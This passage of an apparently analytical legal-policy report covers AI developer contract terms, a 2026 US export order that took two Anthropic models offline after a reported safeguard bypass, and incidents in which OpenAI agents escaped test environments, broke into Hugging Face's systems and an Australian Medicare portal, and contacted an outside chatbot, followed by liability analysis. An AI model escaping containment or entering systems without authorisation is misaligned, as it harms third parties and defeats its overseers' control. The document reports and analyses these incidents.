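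The liability caps apply to both sides, but both developers exempt indemnities from their caps, and the indemnities are very unequal. The developers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, while OpenAI's customer must indemnify OpenAI for almost anything the customer's agent might do to a third party. In the example, the customer could owe OpenAI $2 million, while OpenAI would usually owe the customer at most $120,000 for an ordinary breach.

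Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs or to use that violates Anthropic's rules. Clause K.3 removes this duty to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but it does not list ordinary negligence. Because every task begins with an input, Anthropic could argue that most claims about agents relate to the customer's inputs. The customer would then have to persuade an arbitrator to read the duty more narrowly.

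Cloud companies are changing their contract terms in ways similar to OpenAI. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* records an October 2026 change that extended Google's indemnification clause to breaches involving AI agents.

The Institute's claim leaves out protection that customers receive. If a newspaper sues a small business over text that the model copied, the developer may pay for the defence and the damages without a cap. But OpenAI excludes beta services from this protection, and customers lose it for API output if they ignored relevant safety features. The clauses don't distinguish between large and small customers. Small firms fare worse mainly because they have to accept the standard terms and have fewer assets to pay a successful claim.

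#### The case for caps

Developers have a reasonable argument for limiting what they owe customers for downtime. A developer may earn $500 a month from a business whose agent handles $10 million of invoices. The developer cannot easily price the risk of a halt, because the customer knows much more about what a lost day would cost. One faulty model also affects thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers dislike such risks. Each customer, meanwhile, can decide how much to spend on a backup.

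Liability caps also make a developer's commitment to suspend a model more credible. A developer that owed every customer its lost profits would hesitate to act on an unconfirmed report. Anthropic's clause I.3.b removes much of that concern by excluding liability for suspensions, a little like a safe harbour. O'Brien and colleagues recommended this kind of clause in 2023. The drawback is that an unnecessary suspension costs the developer little more than a justified one.

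None of this justifies making customers pay for harm to third parties when the model is at fault. The developer trained the model and can repair it, and the customer usually can't do either. In such cases, a cap on the developer's liability or an indemnity from the customer makes it cheaper for the developer to keep the service running, which discourages it from halting the service.

### California's 96-hour rule

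California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is a rare example of a law that requires a developer to cut off a business customer. It applies to any company that produces a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The company must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system generates, so that others can identify them as AI-generated. If it licenses the system to another business, the contract must require the licensee to keep that capability.

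A developer that misses the ninety-six-hour deadline for revoking a licence faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state or a local government can seek an injunction and its legal costs against a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its licence. The legislature moved the Act's start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

The rule fills two of the gaps in the standard terms by giving the developer a deadline to act and the customer a statutory duty to stop. The trigger is also easy to check, since the system either marks its output or doesn't. Dangerous behaviour by an agent is much harder to define in advance. SB 942 does not cover agents that delete records, and its four-day deadline would be far too long for them.

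### When the customer needs protection from the switch

A customer may have as much to fear from a supplier that stops service too readily. The US government has more bargaining power than most customers, and OpenAI's agreement for federal buyers shows what terms a customer can obtain. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, approved the agreement on 30 April 2026.

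Federal buyers must still follow OpenAI's policies, but OpenAI can no longer suspend the service because of a violation. Clause 8.2 allows suspension only for legal requirements or security emergencies, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. Under clause 11.2, OpenAI must keep performing during a dispute and comply with the contracting officer's decisions. If OpenAI discontinues a service, clause 2.3 entitles the buyer to a proportionate refund of unused fees. The customer no longer has to indemnify OpenAI, which may be due to federal law rather than bargaining power, since agencies are generally barred from promising open-ended indemnities.

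In March 2026 GSA had proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that went further. Suppliers would have had to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not have refused work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer bound by such terms could still obey a court or a statute, but would find it much harder to stop a lawful use it considered dangerous. The April agreement is milder because it keeps OpenAI's usage policies in force, although it limits how OpenAI can enforce them.

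The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic also concerned a developer's control over a model its customer is using. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no access to do either once the model was running on the military's own closed systems.

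Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a separate procurement law. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether the government may exclude a supplier for insisting on its own limits.

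The department's concern was valid, because a military unit that loses a model during an operation may be in more danger than one that never had it. But the same contract terms would make it harder for a developer to stop a faulty model. The April agreement is a workable compromise for most services because it separates emergencies from policy disagreements. An agency could reasonably ask for more, such as a notice period or an older model held in reserve, while still allowing an emergency halt.

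### Published weights

When a customer uses hosted software, the developer can enforce its terms by revoking the customer's access key. If the customer has its own copy of the software, the developer has to rely on the customer's cooperation or on a court. OpenAI's service terms require customers to delete licensed materials and all copies when the agreement ends (10(c)), but OpenAI cannot delete those copies from the customer's machines.

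Developers have less control over openly published weights, because they may not know who has them. Some developers also give up the right to revoke the licence. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who complies with its terms. OpenAI can stop distributing the files and publish a warning, but it has no contractual right to recall the models. A cloud host's terms would still cover copies on the host's machines.

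## June 2026: the US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic's terms let it cut off a customer when the law prohibits it from providing the service. On 12 June 2026 it cut off all customers' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to them. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical know-how. The department lifted the order after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on its legality.

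### From release to return

Anthropic released both products on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations that look for and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

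The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Press reports and a customer's later lawsuit, covered in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, put the time allowed for compliance at around ninety minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running.

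Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others.

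The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 operate and defend critical infrastructure. They had gone two weeks without it. A list of approved users, of the kind O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023, might have kept them connected throughout, but Anthropic and the government would have had to agree on it before the order arrived.

### The dispute over the evidence

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

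Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it also had outside support. On 14 June more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates new models for the government, tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

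The administration never published its own analysis. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told lawmakers that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he replied that this was CAISI's job. His answer makes the order harder to explain if Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is right.

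The two sides also disagree about what happened beforehand. An anonymous White House official described the order to Politico as "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the tasks in the Amazon report were fairly ordinary. It is weaker evidence that the same method would have failed on a more dangerous task, although Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos. Officials had just learned that outsiders could get past the safeguards on a model of a type that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release, so a halt of a day or two while they checked would have been defensible. The case for eighteen days is much harder to assess, because nobody in government has made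 it in public. The Federal Aviation Administration also acted before it knew the cause of the crashes when it grounded the 737 MAX, but it described the evidence in the order.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Their proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
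- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A shared scale would help officials distinguish a fault that the developer can fix in its own time from one that justifies a halt. Officials would need to check the scale independently, though, because the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

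### How an export rule stopped a hosted service

US export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so they could have used Fable 5 without a licence.

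BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it in confidence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about products for China, according to a legal overview on Mondaq. Kessler told the House hearing that BIS does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments to send these letters, although it does when it reviews a licence application. BIS can therefore act quickly, and few people examine the letters beforehand.

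The government did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Perez's description of the order's legal basis as unstated is therefore out of date. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence in listed countries. Lutnick did not explain which military use he had in mind. His requirement extended far beyond the listed countries, applying "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report.

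Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Wilfully breaching such an order is a crime, as the Justice Department explains in a court filing. The Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation, and up to twenty years in prison for individuals. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials had counted each foreign user as one violation, serving 10,000 of them after the deadline could have exposed Anthropic to $3 billion in civil penalties. Keeping the models running while waiting for a judge would have been reckless, even for a company confident of winning in court.

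The order was therefore a credible but crude halt, because export controls distinguish people by nationality and location, whereas the danger from a model depends on what people do with it. If the forty harmful accounts in the earlier example all belonged to American firms with American staff, an export order would not forbid the developer to serve them. They would lose access only if the developer, like Anthropic, could not separate them from the users it was forbidden to serve.

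That may change. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If nationality checks worked, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The suspension would cause smaller losses, but a dangerous American customer would keep its access.

### The legal challenges that an order could meet

#### Statutory authority

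The strongest objection is probably that using a hosted model is not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests that at least some legislators think BIS lacks that authority now.

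The government's best reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, with effort, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports, so the mere possibility of extraction is apparently not enough to make something a deemed export.

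Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This argument would fit a model that writes code for attacking computers. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

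The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. A court could have upheld that part and struck down the rest, which would have put the models back online for customers.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. The government would probably answer that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait for this process.

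Challengers also face a demanding standard because the Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. They may have to prove that the department broke a clear and mandatory limit. Plaintiffs whom the department had blacklisted over alleged human-rights abuses argued this before the D.C. Circuit in a 2022 case with an opinion by Judge Katsas, but they did not get an injunction.

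#### Due process

The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. Anthropic had no meaningful notice or hearing. The government would argue that it can act first in an emergency and hear the company later, and that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. The first argument has some support in *General Electric v. Jackson*, where the D.C. Circuit left open whether a true emergency could excuse the lack of a prior hearing. The second helps the government less, because the order also ended Anthropic's service to Americans. Officials could blame that on Anthropic's inability to check nationality, but they had given the company one evening to build a system to do so.

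#### Free speech

A model's answers are information, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to publish it. Export law partly reflects this by exempting published software, and Anthropic could have argued that a product available to the public counted as published. US sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials".

The government would point out that Lutnick did not use the sanctions statute, and argue that he was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of any opinions the tool might express. That argument is good when the tool is writing code that exploits a vulnerability. But the order also covered helping a lawyer draft a motion and answering a student's history question, and the argument is poor for those uses.

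Anthropic might also have argued that the order was retaliation for its dispute with the Pentagon. That argument became somewhat stronger in August, when a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the Commerce Department could cite the Amazon report as its own reason for acting, and it later restored access.

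#### Compensation for a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. A claim over the June order would probably fail. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban was not automatically a taking, and Anthropic lost the use of its models for less than three weeks. A customer would have an even harder case. In *Omnia* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output, and a company with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. A business that loses its supplier's model to an export order is in much the same position.

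#### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The only known challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company alleged the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. The company also planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

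The models came back a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her complaint is fair, because an order that lasts eighteen days will usually end before a court can rule on it. The department can then use the same power again, and neither it nor its next target will know whether that is lawful.

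### The conditions for lifting the order

In his first letter, Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence but did not list any faults for it to correct. The four House members asked what criteria he would use to restore access. The eventual conditions were set in private negotiation.

The technical fix was fairly narrow. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which makes the restored service slightly less convenient for customers.

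Anthropic's other commitments went well beyond the original fault. Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*, who saw the letter of 30 June, report that the company agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future models. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, provide computing power for government testing, and share threat reports before publishing them. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

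A company whose best products are offline is in a weak position to resist such terms, and Anthropic was also preparing to go public. It may have been willing to accept most of them anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Still, officials used a suspension over one bypass to obtain promises about models that did not yet exist. Italy's data-protection authority also negotiated over ChatGPT in 2023, but it published its conditions and deadlines, so other companies could see what it expected. The Atlantic Council objects that the private agreement with Anthropic gives the next developer no such guidance.

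### What customers lost

Nobody has published an estimate of the total loss. Legion described its own loss as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The strong language is unsurprising, since a plaintiff must show irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction. The claim is hard to accept in full because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available, though Legion may well have wasted work and fallen behind competitors.

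Governments also lost access. The order, which the department justified on security grounds, interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's safety testing of the two models.

Because of the suspension, subscribers lost the last ten days of a fourteen-day introductory offer. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that paid plans were to include Fable 5 until 22 June, after which users would have to buy credits. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in those plans again for seven days, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance, which partly made up for the lost days. Anthropic apologised for the disruption on 12 June and thanked its users on 30 June, but it announced no refunds in either statement. There is no public sign that the government compensated anyone.

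Customers who paid per request paid nothing for requests they could not make, but they bore the cost of switching to another model and of any lost business. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability for losses from a permitted suspension. A customer with an all-American staff could have argued that the contract did not permit the suspension, because the law did not prohibit Anthropic from serving that customer. Anthropic would have replied that it could not lawfully keep the service open without knowing who was using it. Few customers would have found the argument worth pursuing, because damages were capped and arbitration was required.

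### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which directed agencies to establish a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to an advanced model for up to thirty days before release. The government and the developer could also choose trusted partners for early access. The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covered. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The executive order therefore gave Lutnick no authority for his letter to Anthropic.

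OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 followed this gentler approach, although the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI showed the model to the government, and on 26 June released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability, and by 9 July it had released the model generally. The voluntary agreements that gave the government its leverage date from 2024, according to Perez.

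| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence under export law | Asked for a limited release |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Effect on customers | Everyone lost access | Most had to wait |
| Time until general availability | Nineteen days for Fable 5 | Thirteen days |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
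| What a court could review | The letter | Perhaps nothing |

A delay before release is much less disruptive than a halt afterwards, because no business has yet built anything on the model, and that is a good argument for early testing. But the framework is voluntary only in form. OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's best models were offline, and it could hardly have ignored that example. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told the House hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's approach.

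### How critics would limit the power

Few of the critics deny that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) puts more weight on the danger from the state. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

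The Atlantic Council has the most detailed proposal. It would have CAISI assess the danger and let BIS restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. The criteria would be public, and an emergency order would require:

- a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the company has to suspend public access
- delivery of that finding to the relevant congressional committees within forty-eight hours
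- expiry after thirty days, unless the government renews the order with new evidence.

The expiry rule would not have helped Anthropic, whose models returned before it would have applied. The written finding would have mattered a great deal, because the government would have had to explain a danger that it never described in public. But the standard may be too strict. The forty accounts would probably meet it, because their agents are already deleting records. If a model could help someone attack a power grid but had not yet done so, officials could not suspend it until the harm began. Aviation and hazardous-waste law both let officials act on a sufficiently serious threat.

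Kessler resisted calls for more rulemaking, telling the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". If BIS's existing rules cover models at all, it could use them to publish a temporary export classification with technical thresholds for models of concern, as Mayer Brown describes. Every developer would then know in advance when it needed a licence, but the rule would still restrict only foreign users.

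## June to December 2026: intrusions by AI agents and the claims for their cost

Anthropic's customers bore most of the losses from the June order. That month an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both victims lost little or no data. Most of the cost came from finding out what the agents had done, and existing law makes it hard for victims to recover that cost from anyone else.

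### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. No customer was involved, so OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

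Hugging Face, which had stopped the agents, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were to blame. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the agents' credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI could have halted the agents itself at any point, but it did not know that they were attacking anyone. It had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

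IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, which spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The agents reached only five data sets of customer content, which seemed to be related to the tests. Hugging Face therefore had little to restore, but it had to investigate to find that out, and it did so itself.

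OpenAI paid for its own part of the response. In July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, searching its records for other incidents, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026).

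Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of the agents' activity. He wanted the computing power to develop better defences against such attacks, not to cover Hugging Face's expenses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. A week later, Delangue told CNN only that the two companies were having "good" talks.

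Delangue also ruled out a lawsuit. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on the interview, explains that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, has neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. He still thought that existing law should hold companies responsible for such errors. If a well-known technology company with a good record of the attack won't sue, a small business with worse records is even less likely to.

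### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

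The Australian government did not know about this for twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had found the incident while reviewing old test and training runs.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
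- The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox.
- They began testing the reported weakness on 14 September and confirmed it on the 15th.
- The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber-security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Nobody appears to have stopped this intrusion. OpenAI detected it nearly two months after the access, when there was nothing left to stop. A suspension order would not have helped either, because the officials who might have issued one did not know about the agent.

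The Australian public paid for most of the response. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to confirm the weakness and repair it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a task force, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, and began a forensic investigation with its electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The effort was large for a minor breach, but officials could not tell it was minor until they had done much of the work.

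They also had to rely on OpenAI to learn the extent of the problem. When the Prime Minister announced the breach in late September, his deputy said that contacts with three other sites seemed entirely normal. About a week later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also hacked a New South Wales government website and read historical non-public data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of suspicious activity. It said it would rather notify too many than too few, so that each could investigate. That policy is sensible, but it leaves each recipient to pay for its own investigation.

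OpenAI first offered a briefing and supporting evidence. On 29 September it apologised and promised an Australian task force and credits from a $1 billion fund that subsidises the protection of essential services, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The credits would help pay for future work, but press reports mention no repayment of what the agencies had already spent. The government said it would pursue criminal charges if it could, but had not yet determined who was legally responsible.

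Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future. He also supported mandatory reporting, which the government was already considering for planned legislation. Earlier notice would let victims start repairs sooner but would not change who pays for them.

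### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims.

Bonta brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. In the other, he alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

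Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

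The allegation most relevant to suspension concerns a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the allegation, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

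OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's efforts since July to understand and address the problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards among those efforts. When Bonta filed the suit, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

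#### What the state could win

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its review in a day. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions inside and around Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. California courts have some freedom in deciding what to count, so OpenAI would strongly contest that decision.

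None of this money would repay Hugging Face for its investigation. Civil penalties go to public bodies. The return of money or property covers only what OpenAI gained, and OpenAI gained nothing from the week Hugging Face's engineers spent studying logs.

An abatement order might do more for future victims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes, although it narrowed the group of homes covered. A court could similarly make OpenAI pay to remove a danger, for example by helping organisations repair weaknesses that its agents had exposed. It would first have to find that the danger still existed. An injunction may matter more for suspension, because a judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI had better controls and punish any breach as contempt of court.

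### How a firm might recover $2 million

Suppose an agent from one of the forty accounts in the earlier example enters the computers of a wholesaler in California. It copies files but deletes nothing. The wholesaler spends $2 million on containing the intrusion: $1.2 million on outside investigators, $500,000 on rebuilding servers and replacing passwords, and $300,000 on overtime. The wholesaler can tell from its logs which developer's model the agent used. It has no contract with the developer or with the business that ran the agent.

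#### Negligence

The wholesaler would have to prove that the developer or the business failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its loss. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to understand an AI system's inner workings to assign liability. If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer carelessness from that alone. An agent's presence inside a stranger's computers could support a similar inference, and evidence that the developer had ignored warnings would strengthen it.

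OpenAI's reply to California, that every major laboratory has the same problem, would be a partial defence here. Courts consider what is normal in an industry, but they can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

The harder problem is that most US states, including California, usually don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by another's negligence. The main exceptions are for claimants who also suffered an injury or property damage, or who have a special relationship with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. The court feared that liability would otherwise have no clear limit,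 since almost every business nearby had lost something.

The developer would argue that the wholesaler has lost only money, because no file is missing. The wholesaler would answer that it had to rebuild its servers, which is at least close to property damage. Courts disagree about whether interference with software or data counts as physical damage, so the $500,000 for rebuilding is probably the part of the bill that the wholesaler is most likely to recover.

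The reason for the rule does not fit this case very well, because the agent entered the wholesaler's own computers and only a limited number of firms can make that complaint. A shop that ran out of stock because the wholesaler's systems were down looks much more like the businesses near the gas leak. A court could allow the wholesaler's claim and reject the shop's without creating unlimited liability, but the wholesaler would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether the court would.

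That expense may determine whether the wholesaler pursues the claim. If its lawyers expect to charge $600,000 and put the chance of winning the full $2 million at 25 per cent, the expected award is $500,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins, so the wholesaler would do better to drop the claim.

Public agencies face a further difficulty because American courts have often held that taxpayers must pay for emergency services unless a statute provides otherwise. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to let an Arizona city recover the cost of an evacuation from the railway whose train had derailed. An American agency in Services Australia's position might recover the cost of repairing its own portal, as any owner could, but probably not the cost of the police or intelligence officers who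 helped.

#### Strict liability

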